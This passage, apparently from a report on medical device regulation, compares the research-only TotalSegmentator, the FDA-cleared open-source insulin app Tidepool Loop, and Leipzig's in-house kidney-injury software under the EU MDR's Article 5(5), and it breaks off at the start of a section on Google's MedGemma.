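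Some hospitals can now run TotalSegmentator on the same platform as their authorized AI products. In June 2026, the Munich company deepc and University Hospital Basel announced that they had added it to deepcOS, which connects AI tools to a hospital's image archive. Their announcement, which the investor Sofinnova Partners published as *deepc and University Hospital Basel Bring One of the World's Most Widely...* (2026), states that the arrangement is for research only and that nobody has submitted TotalSegmentator for CE marking or FDA clearance as a standalone device.

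This arrangement has advantages over a copy on a radiologist's own computer, because the hospital can see that the program is there, control who uses it and manage updates. According to deepc, hospitals can govern each tool on the platform according to its purpose and regulatory status. But TotalSegmentator's output includes the volume of each organ, and if a hospital let those volumes appear beside results from cleared products, a busy doctor might not notice that they came from a research tool.

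Wasserthal, one of the developers, told the RSNA that the MRI version could help with treatment planning, monitoring disease and finding unsuspected conditions on existing scans. He was describing possible uses. The developers do not offer the program for clinical use, as the notice on the project page makes clear.

### A decision based on a free liver volume

Suppose a patient has a tumor in the right side of the liver. The surgeon will operate only if at least 30% of the liver would remain, because a smaller remnant might fail. A radiologist runs the free TotalSegmentator program in an image viewer and gets 1,500 ml for the whole liver. She marks the part that would remain, which measures 480 ml, or 32%, and the surgeon decides to operate. However, the program has left out 200 ml of healthy liver next to the tumor. The true total is 1,700 ml, so only 28% would remain.

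The program's outline in this example has a Dice score of 0.94, about the published average for all structures. Large organs such as the liver are usually easier to outline than small ones, so an omission this large would probably be unusual. But an average score doesn't limit the error in a single patient, and Dice doesn't measure volume directly. An outline with exactly the right volume could also score 0.94 if it were slightly out of place.

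The same weights in a cleared product for planning liver surgery would produce the same outline from the same scan and settings, with the same 200 ml missing. The safeguards around the weights would differ. Three cleared products show what these safeguards can look like: AAQ; MuscleView 2.0, which measures muscle, bone and fat on MRI (FDA summary, 2025); and InferOperate Suite, which is used to plan surgery (FDA clearance letter and summary, 2026).

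| Safeguard | Example from a cleared product | Free TotalSegmentator |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which patients | MuscleView is not for patients with tumors in the trunk, arms or legs | No clinical use, so no list of suitable patients |
| Testing for the stated use | InferOperate's liver outlines averaged a Dice score of 0.98 on 61 independent scans, against a target of 0.87 | Research tests, mainly on scans from Basel |
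| Fixed settings | MuscleView has no settings that users can change | Users can choose a faster, less precise mode |
| Rejection of unsuitable scans | AAQ stops if it can't find L1 to L5 | Users are responsible for checking the scan |
| Action after an error | Manufacturers must investigate complaints and report serious injuries | The developers have no such duties |

Not all of these would have protected the patient. InferOperate's 0.98 is also an average, and its target of 0.87 is lower than TotalSegmentator's published average, so clearance doesn't prove that a product outlines the liver better than the free program. The most useful safeguard before the operation might be a limit on which patients the product can be used for. If the company had found that its product often missed tissue next to large tumors, it could have excluded patients with such tumors, and the radiologist would have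 known to outline the liver by hand.

She could also have found the mistake by checking the outline on each slice. MuscleView's instructions require users to review and edit its results, and a careful radiologist can do the same with free software. But she can't supply the safeguard that comes after a mistake is found. The manufacturer of a cleared product would have to investigate if she reported the missing 200 ml, and it might have to warn other hospitals. The Basel researchers might well fix the fault, but they have no list of the hospitals that rely on the program for surgery.

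### How often this happens

As with other research models, there seem to be no reliable figures on clinical use of the free version. The RSNA's numbers combine all uses, and the deepc announcement repeated them 16 months later without separating research from clinical work. TotalSegmentator sends anonymous usage statistics to its developers unless the user turns this off, but a record of a processed scan wouldn't show whether the result affected a patient's treatment.

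Even 100,000 images a day could come mostly from research. Wasserthal and colleagues ran TotalSegmentator on 4,004 CT scans for a single study of how organs change with age, and 25 projects of that size would account for a typical day's images. But if only one image in a thousand were for patient care, that would still be 100 a day. To find out how many are for patient care, researchers could survey radiology departments or check which programs produced the organ volumes in a sample of patients' reports.

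## Tidepool Loop: an open-source insulin dosing app that was cleared

Loop is an iPhone app that adjusts insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin. The patients and parents who wrote it meant it for treatment from the start, whereas TotalSegmentator's developers don't offer their program for patient care. Thousands of people used Loop without authorization before the nonprofit Tidepool took responsibility for one version and obtained FDA clearance for it in January 2023.

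Loop uses a predictive control algorithm, not a trained neural network. The algorithm uses fixed formulas to forecast the patient's glucose from settings that the patient and doctor have chosen. A trained model that did the same job would also be a medical device, and its makers would face the same questions about evidence and responsibility.

### How Loop works out a dose

An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes, an insulin pump, and an algorithm that uses the sensor's readings to control the pump. The pump gives a small background dose (basal insulin) all day and larger single doses (boluses) for meals and high readings.

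The app forecasts glucose by adding up several effects, according to *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021). Carbohydrates the user has entered raise the forecast, and insulin already delivered lowers it. Loop then adjusts for the recent trend in glucose readings and for errors in its recent forecasts.

Suppose a woman's glucose is 150 mg/dL and her target is 100. In her settings, one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL and covers 10 grams of carbohydrate. Two units from an earlier dose have yet to act and will lower her glucose by 100. She has just eaten 30 grams of carbohydrate, which will raise it by 150. If her readings are steady, the forecast is 150 − 100 + 150 = 200 mg/dL. That is 100 above her target, so she needs two more units. Loop can temporarily raise her basal insulin or recommend a bolus for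 her to confirm.

If she enters 60 grams by mistake, the forecast rises to 350 and the recommended dose to five units. The three extra units would lower her glucose by 150 mg/dL. Loop would cut her basal insulin as her readings fell, but it can't take back insulin that the pump has already delivered. She could have a *severe hypoglycemia* event, in which her glucose falls so low that she needs someone else's help.

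### From a patients' project to a manufacturer

Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed Loop in 2015. At first, it worked only with older Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands, and it needed a small radio device, the RileyLink, to relay messages between phone and pump. Users had to build the app from source code. By February 2020, orders for the RileyLink suggested that up to 9,000 people used Loop. They belonged to a wider movement of people with diabetes who shared software under the slogan "We are not waiting".

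In 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors about unauthorized diabetes devices. It had received a report of a patient who needed medical attention for an insulin overdose after combining an illegally marketed glucose monitor with an unauthorized dosing system. The agency did not name the system. It accused manufacturers of illegal marketing but only advised patients, who might be building such systems themselves, to use devices it had reviewed.

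By then Tidepool was already working on an authorized version. Howard Look had founded the nonprofit in 2013, two years after his daughter's diagnosis, and it already made software for viewing diabetes data. In 2018 Tidepool forked the Loop code. Look told T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organization, that Tidepool brought this code into its existing quality management system. The fork stayed public throughout, according to *From Pull Request to Patient Safety*, a talk by Otala, Tidepool's head of engineering. But the community had never written formal requirements for Loop, so Tidepool had to write them and trace each one to code and tests.

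The FDA received Tidepool's application on December 17, 2020, and cleared the app on January 23, 2023. According to the database page *K203689*, the review took 767 days, compared with an average of 88 for the relevant FDA panel. Look partly blamed the pandemic, when one of Tidepool's contacts at the agency had about 900 COVID-19 tests waiting for review. Tidepool was also a first-time applicant with an unusual product.

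### The evidence for clearance

Tidepool used the 510(k) route, and its predicate was Tandem's Control-IQ, a dosing algorithm inside an insulin pump. The FDA requires data on how this type of device performs in the people who will use it, which it does not require for many other 510(k) devices.

Tidepool relied on people who were already using Loop or about to start. Lum and colleagues followed 558 new users, aged 1 to 71, for six months. Participants set up the app with help from the community, not the researchers. Their phones uploaded glucose and insulin data automatically, and they answered a weekly survey about serious problems.

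The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Tidepool Loop* reproduces, focuses on a smaller group of 175 new and existing users. They were at least six years old, used one of the two permitted insulins, and kept their settings within Tidepool's limits at least 90% of the time. "Time in range" in the table below is the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| | Lum and colleagues | FDA's group |
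|---|---|---|
| Participants | 558 | 175 |
| Time in range before | 67% | 62% |
| Time in range over six months | 73% | 70% |
| Severe hypoglycemia before, per 100 person-years | 181 | 192 |
| Severe hypoglycemia during the study, per 100 person-years | 18.7 | 42.3 |

The improvement in time in range is credible because sensors measured it and it appeared on the first day. The apparent drop in severe hypoglycemia is less certain. Participants recalled the events from before the study, whereas Lum and colleagues counted events reported during it only if they were confirmed. The study also had no control group, and people may have started Loop after an unusually bad few months. The researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they had supplied too little data, and some of these people may have had trouble with the app.

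Lum and colleagues attributed one of the 51 severe events in their group to Loop. They confirmed no cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid that too little insulin can cause.

The FDA's group included only 19 people aged 14 to 17. Their rate of severe hypoglycemia rose from 42.1 to 88.8 per 100 person-years, but this reflects two events before the study and five during it, all five in two people. These events were too few to show whether the app was riskier for teenagers. The FDA noted that adolescents were underrepresented and that most participants were white and had relatively high incomes and levels of education. It cleared the app and said it would order a safety study after launch.

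The rest of the application dealt with the product rather than its effect on glucose. Tidepool tested the final design in simulated situations with 51 users, including children and their caregivers. It also analyzed hazards, had the app's security tested through deliberate attacks, and listed every software component. Tidepool later wrote in a blog post that the work involved hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests.

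### A randomized trial of a different system

A stronger study of open-source insulin dosing appeared in September 2022, while the FDA was still reviewing Tidepool Loop. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the CREATE trial, which randomly assigned 97 people aged 7 to 70 to two groups for 24 weeks. Forty-four used an open-source dosing system, and the other 53 used an insulin pump and a glucose sensor without automated dosing.

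Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. No one in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

The trial cannot establish that Loop is safe or effective. Participants used a pump that was not yet on sale and a modified version of AndroidAPS, an Android app with a different algorithm called OpenAPS. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, with 44 people over 24 weeks, or about 20 person-years. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero events in that time are still compatible with a true rate of about 15 per 100 person-years, not far below the rate Lum and colleagues found.

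*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared young people in British Columbia who used Loop or one of two other open-source systems with users of a commercial Tandem system, and found similar glucose control. But the families had chosen their own systems, and those able to build an app may differ from the rest in ways that also affect glucose.

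### What the FDA cleared

The clearance covers Tidepool's controlled version of the app, on prescription, for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. The app must work with an *integrated continuous glucose monitor* and an *alternate controller enabled* pump, device types that the FDA defined so that parts from different makers can work together. It may be used only with the insulins NovoLog and Humalog. The stated use excludes pregnant women and people taking certain other diabetes drugs. The software also won't run with a sensor or pump that Tidepool hasn't validated, whereas community users could connect any device their code supported.

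Tidepool can add new sensors and pumps without another 510(k) if it follows test procedures that the FDA reviewed with the application. This works much like a predetermined change control plan. Changes outside those procedures may need a new application.

The community's Loop still has no authorization. The two projects exchange code several times a year, but Tidepool has to do a lot of work on any code it takes. Otala gives the example of presets, a feature the community had already written that lets users save groups of settings. To include it in version 2.0 of Tidepool Loop, Tidepool had to write 12 requirements, assess 64 risks, run 69 tests, produce training material and test the feature with users.

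#### Forks of a cleared program

Tidepool's code is on GitHub, where anyone can copy and change it. An app that a parent builds from that code is not the cleared product, and neither is a copy of AAQ's public code that a hospital downloads. A company that wants to sell a modified version needs its own clearance.

DEKA, which makes an insulin pump, rewrote Tidepool's algorithm in another programming language so that it could run inside the pump instead of on a phone. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* calls the result, DEKA Loop, a "ported version" of Tidepool Loop. DEKA cited Tidepool Loop as its predicate and had to show that the two programs gave the same doses.

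DEKA's engineers first compared the two programs' code unit by unit. They then gave both programs 25 sets of inputs and compared their recommendations and intermediate calculations, which matched almost exactly. They also ran both on a simulated patient through 15 realistic days, with events such as meals, exercise and lost sensor signals. Finally, they generated about a million random 24-hour sequences, and the programs performed equivalently in 99.76% of them. In the other 0.24%, or roughly 2,400 simulated days, tiny rounding differences pushed a value across a fixed threshold and changed what happened next. DEKA reviewed all of these cases and concluded that its algorithm had behaved as intended.

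The FDA accepted these tests in place of a new clinical study. DEKA could therefore reuse Tidepool's evidence, but it still needed its own authorization. The gaps in that evidence also applied to DEKA Loop, and the FDA said it would order a postmarket study of the app for the same reasons as before.

European law is less settled. In *The AMPEL Platform*, Steinbach, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if an independent developer published a branch of an open-source program that had a CE mark. They work at Leipzig's university hospital, which develops its own decision support software, and they know of no European example that answers this.

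### How the algorithm reached patients

Tidepool Loop did not go on sale after it was cleared, because no compatible pump was available. Tidepool had announced partnerships with Medtronic and Insulet in 2018 and 2019. Tidepool and Medtronic later stopped developing a compatible pump, and Insulet focused on its own automated system, Omnipod 5. When the FDA cleared DEKA Loop, Tidepool had still not begun distributing its app, so the planned post-launch safety study had not begun either.

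Patients now get the algorithm through twiist, a system sold by Sequel Med Tech that combines DEKA's pump and software with a glucose sensor. The FDA cleared twiist on March 18, 2024 (epocrates, *Sequel Med Tech’s twiist offers novel insulin management*, 2024). After a limited launch, it was on general sale by January 2026 (HCPLive, 2026).

Tidepool Loop does not appear to be in use as a separate product. In June, Tidepool (2026) described it as commercially available through "partner-developed adaptations" such as twiist. An Android version is still unreleased and will need FDA clearance. Otala ends his talk by arguing that people whose lives depend on an algorithm should be able to read it. A twiist user can read Tidepool's public code, but the pump runs DEKA's translation of it.

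Tidepool also has limited control over whether its algorithm stays in the pump. In January 2026 Sequel announced that it would add an algorithm from the French company Diabeloop to twiist. Diabettech's *A “twiist” of Fate* interprets this as a search for a system that requires less of its users. Sequel now has an alternative to Tidepool's algorithm, although this doesn't mean it will remove Tidepool's.

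### A quality system that others can copy

Tidepool has also published its quality management system, under the name qmsOS. Other developers can read and adapt its procedures, which use common tools such as Google Docs and the task tracker Jira. In April 2025, Tidepool announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had certified the system to ISO 13485 after a two-stage audit. The FDA had cleared the app more than two years earlier, so the certificate played no part in that decision.

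A small group could save months by starting from these documents. It would still have to follow the procedures, keep records and pass its own audit, because Tidepool's certificate covers only Tidepool. At least one of the published documents leaves out the EU's requirements. Otala says Tidepool's first attempt, which used Jira's standard settings, did not work because Jira doesn't enforce the links between requirements, risks and tests that auditors expect to follow. He estimates that Tidepool could now do the whole job in half the time.

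### Whether Tidepool Loop is the only one

Bunkerhill Health's AAQ, a program for measuring the aorta, also has FDA clearance and public code, so Steinbach and colleagues go too far in calling Tidepool's app the only open-source medical device software with FDA clearance. There may be other exceptions.

*A Historic FDA Clearance* (Edmiston, 2024) calls Tidepool Loop the first fully interoperable, open-source diabetes technology to obtain clearance, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Tidepool develops its product in public and publishes its quality procedures, whereas Bunkerhill adopted a program that university researchers had released.

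### What other projects lack

Tidepool thanked the Helmsley Charitable Trust, the diabetes charity JDRF and hundreds of other foundations and individuals for funding work that sales could not yet support. Few research groups have such donors, although a company can sometimes take their place, as Bunkerhill did for AAQ.

Loop's users may be harder to replace. People with diabetes ran Loop on themselves, noticed its effects every day and wanted an authorized version enough to share their data. Their glucose sensors also recorded the outcome that mattered, at almost no extra cost. Patients whose chest X-rays are read by an open-source model usually don't know the model exists, and somebody has to find out months later whether its answer was right.

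Tidepool also applied under a suitable device category, which the FDA had created for Control-IQ in 2019. The category lets the agency review the algorithm separately from the pump and sensor. JDRF had worked with the agency to establish the regulatory pathways for such systems. An open-source program that detects nodules on CT scans could also find a US category and a predicate, but a general medical chatbot would struggle to.

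The European Union has no equivalent category with its own technical requirements. In *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop*, Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) expect that Tidepool Loop would fall into class III, the EU's highest risk class. To rely on clinical data from a similar device, Tidepool would need a contract giving it full access to the other manufacturer's technical documents, and a competitor has little reason to sign one.

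## Leipzig: hospital-made software and the limits on publishing it

In early 2026, the university hospital in Leipzig, Germany, began using LAMPE, a program its own staff had written to warn of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). LAMPE has no CE mark, and no notified body assessed it. Article 5(5) of the MDR allows the hospital, as the manufacturer, to use the program, but only in its own care. The hospital might lose that right if it published LAMPE, whereas Tidepool could publish its code without risking its FDA clearance.

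### The conditions of Article 5(5)

An *in-house device* is one that a health institution in the EU both makes and uses. The exemption for these devices has conditions, which MDCG explains in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023).

The device must stay within one legal entity. Several hospitals can belong to the same entity if they share an organizer and a quality system, and a single hospital can contain more than one entity. Staff may use the software remotely, but patients may not use it at home. Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health industry portal, describes software from Heidelberg that lets cancer patients report symptoms on their phones and gives a doctor a score and a recommendation. That software could not be an in-house device under MDCG's criteria. Steinbach and colleagues also warn that if a university and its hospital are separate entities,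 the single-entity rule may require developers to transfer to the hospital.

The hospital must also show that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs well enough. Saving money is not a sufficient reason. A hospital that wrote its own program to flag pneumothorax would have to explain why the certified programs don't suit its patients, perhaps because they perform poorly on images from the portable machines in intensive care. If a company later launched a better product, the hospital might no longer be able to justify using its own.

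The hospital needs an "appropriate" quality management system, and it must document the device's design, manufacture, performance and intended purpose. It must publish a declaration identifying the device and confirming that the device meets the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I. It must also answer questions from the national authority, review its experience with the device and correct any faults. It may not manufacture the device on an industrial scale, and member states can restrict particular types of in-house device.

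| | CE-marked software | In-house software |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review before use | Notified body, except in class I | None |
| Annex I requirements | Apply | Apply |
| Public record | EU device database | Hospital's own declaration |
| Permitted users | Any hospital, within the stated purpose | Only the institution that made it |

These conditions also apply to some software that a hospital downloads. If a hospital gives a research-only product a medical purpose, MDCG considers the hospital bound by Article 5(5). It treats a decision by an individual doctor differently. A hospital that made TotalSegmentator its standard tool for planning liver surgery would therefore have to document it as an in-house device. It would also have to explain why no certified product for outlining the liver was good enough, which could be difficult.

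### What LAMPE computes

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so a rise suggests that they are failing. Each new creatinine result triggers LAMPE, which looks back over up to seven days of the patient's data. Kister, Remmler and colleagues (2021), in *Acute kidney injury and its progression in hospitalized patients*, describe the method, which uses the lowest result of the previous seven days as the baseline and stages from an international guideline:

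- **Stage 1:** 1.5 to 1.9 times the baseline, or a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dl
- **Stage 2:** 2.0 to 2.9 times the baseline
- **Stage 3:** at least 3 times the baseline, a rise to 4.0 mg/dl or more, or the start of dialysis

If a patient's lowest result was 0.8 mg/dl and today's is 1.8, the ratio is 2.25, which means stage 2. LAMPE also checks whether the patient is receiving vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. It rates the finding yellow or red and emails a pharmacy team. Staff can open a page that explains the result and recommends what to do.

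The hospital describes LAMPE as AI, but the kidney score applies fixed thresholds rather than using a trained model. The score runs on AMPEL (German for "traffic light"), a general platform that passes new patient data to scoring programs and sends out their alerts. A hospital could connect a trained sepsis model to AMPEL in the same way, and the same Article 5(5) conditions would apply.

#### The evidence for the kidney score

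Kister and colleagues applied the score to 80,389 past cases of adults with at least two creatinine results, from Leipzig and two smaller hospitals. The score detected kidney injury in 9,700 cases (12.1%). In 55.8% of these, the hospitals had not recorded the diagnostic code for acute kidney failure. Doctors may have missed some of these injuries, but they may also have treated others without coding them. In Leipzig, staff measured creatinine again after the injury in 88.4% of cases.

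The study did not report the score's *sensitivity* or *specificity*, the shares of patients with and without the condition that a test classifies correctly. Its figures suggest that the score misses some patients. Of the cases in which it found no kidney injury, 5.3% (about 3,700) had the code for it, compared with about 4,300 coded cases that the score did find. Kister and colleagues explain that they had no data on urine output, which the guideline also uses. Some patients may also have arrived with damaged kidneys and then improved, and a score that looks for a rise could miss them. Codes are an unreliable standard too, so these numbers cannot replace a proper test of accuracy. The hospital has since published the current score's source code with a validation dataset, so outsiders can run such tests.

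In six months of operation, LAMPE alerted staff to 3,755 anomalies, or about 20 a day. Twrdik, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) describe the software in a companion paper, *The AMPEL Platform*, and plan to report separately on how many of these anomalies were clinically relevant. A University of Leipzig Medical Center document with the same title claims that more than half of the cases AMPEL detected would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Comparing patients with and without the alerts would better test their value, and the hospital's *Model Overview* lists the kidney algorithm as being in a randomized study.

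An earlier research version of AMPEL ran in Leipzig and at the two smaller hospitals. *The Clinical Decision Support System AMPEL for Laboratory Diagnostics* describes an on-screen notice to doctors that AMPEL was a research project and that they should use its results with caution. The smaller hospitals belonged to a separate company, so Leipzig could not have supplied LAMPE to them as an in-house device.

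### A quality system without ISO 13485

The developers had considered founding a company, but the hospital set up a new department for them instead. Steinbach and colleagues say they wanted to produce evidence rather than profits. In-house status helps with this because, according to them, a hospital can test such a device on patients, within its intended purpose, without approval from the national device authority.

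The hospital already had a quality system certified to ISO 9001, a general standard for any industry. It hired an institute at Leipzig University's medical faculty to help add procedures and templates for medical software. The new department then wrote the software from scratch under these procedures and completed the documents for LAMPE. It did not seek certification to ISO 13485.

Steinbach and colleagues argue that people often wrongly describe this certification as a requirement for in-house software. Certification is enough to satisfy the MDR, but it includes requirements that the MDR does not impose on hospitals. They believe this misunderstanding leads some hospitals to abandon their software and others to claim that it isn't a medical device.

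MDCG's guidance supports them. It suggests the MDR's rules for commercial manufacturers, with some exceptions, as a model for an appropriate system, and treats ISO standards as useful where they apply. EU law names a standard, ISO 15189, for in-house laboratory tests, so lawmakers could have named one for other devices too.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside the hospital has to check whether its system is appropriate before doctors rely on the software. An authority can ask for the documents later, but by then a fault may already have harmed patients. The savings are also limited. LAMPE followed seven years of research, and the hospital had to create a department and a subsidiary with regulatory expertise, according to University of Leipzig Medical Center's *UKL establishes its first in-house AI software as a medical device* (2026).

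### Does publishing the code place a device on the market?

If a hospital places its in-house device on the market, it loses the exemption and has to stop using the software. Steinbach and colleagues know of no earlier open-source release of in-house medical software in Europe. The hospital paid for a legal opinion, then published AMPEL under the MIT license without its *data input module*, which translates a hospital's records into messages AMPEL can read. Steinbach and colleagues give three reasons why this release does not place a device on the market.

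#### No medical purpose

They regard the published code as an unfinished product for researchers and software developers, who could turn it into a medical device or use it for a non-medical purpose, such as finding participants for clinical trials.

This is their most convincing argument, because software offered only for developing medical devices is not itself a device. It is weaker for the kidney score, which the hospital published in a separate repository. Detecting kidney injury is a medical purpose, so the hospital would have to say it offers the score only as a component for developers, and promote it only that way.

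#### No data to process

MDCG guidance describes software as instructions that turn input data into output data. No medical device produces data in AMPEL's own format, so Steinbach and colleagues argue that the published code has no input to process and is not software under the MDR.

This argument seems unconvincing, because the hospital has published the message format and a developer can give the program input by writing a few test messages in it. If the argument worked, a company could avoid the MDR by leaving the part that opens X-ray files out of its pneumothorax program. An authority would probably see that as an evasion.

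#### No commercial activity

Supplying software counts as placing it on the market only if done in the course of a commercial activity. Steinbach and colleagues concede that "commercial activity" has no clear definition and that anyone can download AMPEL at any time. They argue that the release is still noncommercial because AMPEL is focused on research, incomplete and permissively licensed.

The Johner Institute takes a much broader view, treating the use of a device in a hospital or doctor's office as a commercial activity even if nobody aims to make a profit. On this view, a free program that hospitals use on patients could count as being on the market, regardless of why its developers published it.

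The Johner Institute decides what counts as "commercial" by what the hospital does with the software, while the Blue Guide's criteria include the supplier's intentions. The Blue Guide's criteria favor Leipzig, and the institute cites no court ruling for its reading. But the MIT license is poor evidence of a noncommercial purpose, because it lets anyone sell the code and companies also release their own software under it. If the Leipzig hospital began charging others to install AMPEL, its position would be harder to defend.

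IPEM, a UK body for medical physicists and engineers, raises a similar question about the exemption itself in *Health Institution Exemption*, its comments on the rule. It asks whether a private hospital that charges patients for care involving its own device has in effect commercialized the device. IPEM would limit the exemption to nonprofit work.

#### The ban on transfers

The third argument would not be enough on its own, although Steinbach and colleagues write that any one of their three would be. Article 5(5) also forbids a hospital to transfer its device to another legal entity, even as a gift, and a hospital in Dresden that downloaded a complete copy of LAMPE would be another legal entity.

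The missing module helps here too, since a hospital that shares an unfinished product can argue that it has not transferred the device. MDCG also lets hospitals share written procedures for making an in-house device, which should cover AMPEL's manuals and document templates. It is less clear whether this permission covers source code, which describes how to make a program but is also most of the program. Steinbach and colleagues say open-source publication in general is still debated.

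### What other hospitals have to do

Each hospital that adopts AMPEL becomes the manufacturer of its own device. Steinbach and colleagues rate how much help the platform offers with each task:

| Task | Help from AMPEL |
|---|---|
| Writing the data input module | None |
| Extending the hospital's quality system | Low |
| Data protection and IT security documents | Low |
| Technical documentation for the hospital's own version | Medium |
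| Checking which AI Act requirements apply | Medium |
| Showing that no equivalent product exists | High |
| Integrating the shared code | High |

The data input module alone can be a large project. In Leipzig, hospital policy barred new software from querying the patient records directly, so the developers used a commercial tool to copy the records continuously into a second database. They then wrote programs that detect each change there and translate it for AMPEL. Another hospital could reuse little of this if it kept its records in a different system.

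A mistake in this module could make a correct score give wrong results. Some laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per liter, in which a normal result of 0.9 mg/dl is about 80. If a hospital's module passed on the 80 without converting it, the kidney score would read it as 80 mg/dl, far above the stage 3 limit of 4.0. Staff would soon notice an alarm for nearly every patient, but they might not notice that some results arrived late or in the wrong order. Programmers elsewhere can check AMPEL's shared code for faults but can't see the module each hospital writes for itself.

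Adopters also inherit AMPEL's weaknesses. The platform stores patient data in a log from which it can't delete a single person's entries. If a patient exercised the right to deletion under EU privacy law, the hospital would have to erase everything and reload the data without that patient. Twrdik and colleagues acknowledge that this needs to change. Their department alone is responsible for security updates, so other hospitals depend on Leipzig to keep funding it.

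TU Dresden's *AMPEL* describes the first test, a project to adapt the platform to Dresden university hospital's systems, write a handbook for other sites and prepare the platform's integration as a medical device. If the project succeeds, it will show how much work the shared code saves. A company could add its own input module and obtain a CE mark for the result, as the MIT license permits. Hospitals with in-house versions might then have to explain why the company's product did not meet their needs.

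### How common in-house software is

Steinbach and colleagues report that only a few hospitals have put in-house medical software into service. They describe Leipzig as the first hospital in Europe with an in-house decision support system of this kind. An exact count would be difficult because each hospital publishes its own declaration instead of registering the device in the EU database. Hospitals that wrongly believe their software is not a device would not publish a declaration.

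British hospitals have faced similar problems. The heads of the UK's nuclear medicine physics departments, whose staff work with radioactive tracers, supported a 2025 national survey of in-house clinical software, subtitled "the calm before the storm". Steinbach and colleagues cite it, along with the Commission's evaluation of the MDR, for their claim that hospitals often abandon such software when they try to meet the full standard for commercial products. A survey of one specialty in one country can't show how often this happens across the EU.

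Guy's and St Thomas', a group of public hospitals in London, published free templates for a quality system in 2025. Its software team advises other public hospitals and has announced an example with completed documents. The templates follow ISO 13485, and Steinbach and colleagues name the London team among those who wrongly present certification as a prerequisite. A hospital that plans to sell its software later might still prefer the London approach, because it would need less new paperwork for a CE mark. One that wants only an in-house device could start from Leipzig's documents.

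The UK never adopted the MDR and has its own exemption for health institutions. *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* limits the use of in-house laboratory tests to the premises where the hospital made them or the immediate vicinity, and forbids their transfer to another legal entity. In August 2025, the UK regulator began consulting on refinements to the exemption (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

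### How the MDR revision would change the rules

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would greatly broaden the exemption. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that it would remove the ban on supply between health institutions and the requirement that no equivalent device exist on the market.

The first change would allow only limited transfers. LabMed, a UK association for laboratory medicine, has compared the current and proposed wording of the parallel Article 5(5) for laboratory tests. Under the proposed wording, a hospital could transfer a device only to another health institution, and only in a public health emergency or if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it. Both hospitals would have to keep the device traceable, and the recipient would have to report incidents to the supplying hospital.

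If the same wording applied to medical software, Leipzig could give Dresden a complete copy of LAMPE, including the data input module. Dresden would still have to connect the module to its own records, but it could start from a working system. Leipzig would also learn of faults that appeared in Dresden.

A public repository wouldn't fit these rules. The hospital couldn't trace anonymous downloads, limit them to health institutions, or make unknown users report incidents. Developers who wanted to publish a complete in-house device would therefore still face the dispute over placing on the market. They might share the full device privately with other hospitals and publish only parts of it.

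Ending the equivalence requirement could matter more in daily practice, because a hospital would no longer risk losing its exemption when a company launched a rival product. It would also let hospitals avoid certified products to save money. Device makers have a stake in this because they pay for assessments that hospitals do not need. In its position on the revision, MedTech Europe (2026) calls for simpler rules for health institutions "while safeguarding CE-marking". The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, wants less paperwork for hospitals and safe sharing of devices, without weakening safety standards.

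### Hospital-made models in the United States

US law has no comparable framework for AI that hospitals make for their own patients, although weak enforcement lets health systems use some of it without authorization. In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, urges Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

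There is a good case for treating these models separately. A company can spread the cost of an FDA application across hundreds of customers, while a hospital that builds a model for itself bears the whole cost. An academic center also has the patient records and researchers to monitor its own model, as NYU Langone did.

But the center would be judging its own software, and its researchers might be reluctant to find fault with a model that had advanced their careers. A faulty sepsis model is also as dangerous in an academic center as in a small community hospital, so the framework would need a better reason than prestige to favor academic centers. Many of these centers also run community hospitals, where patients may differ from those in the researchers' tests. And if a center published its model, Congress would have to decide whether the framework still applied, much as Leipzig has had to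 consider whether publication would end its exemption.

Others want outside oversight of clinical AI. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter, whose licensing proposal the FDA cited in its discussion paper, call for a national Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department. An outside examiner would be less likely to overlook a center's mistakes, but a national office might struggle to keep up with thousands of local models. The University of California's health system, which has six academic centers, asked the health department for "regulatory sandboxes" in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). In a sandbox, a regulator usually relaxes some rules for a limited, supervised trial. A hospital could test its own model this way without a permanent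 exemption, but somebody would still have to decide what happened to the model when the trial ended.

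## MedGemma: from prototype to patient care on an open medical model

MedGemma is a family of open-weight models that Google publishes for developers of medical software. The models take medical text and images as input and produce text. Developers can adapt MedGemma to many jobs, whereas the Leipzig hospital's LAMPE does only one. LAMPE also has a manufacturer, but Google has written MedGemma's terms of use so that Google will not be the manufacturer of what developers build with it.

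### Versions and test results

Google has released three generations. The number in a model's name gives its approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Release | Models | Main abilities or additions |
|---|---|---|
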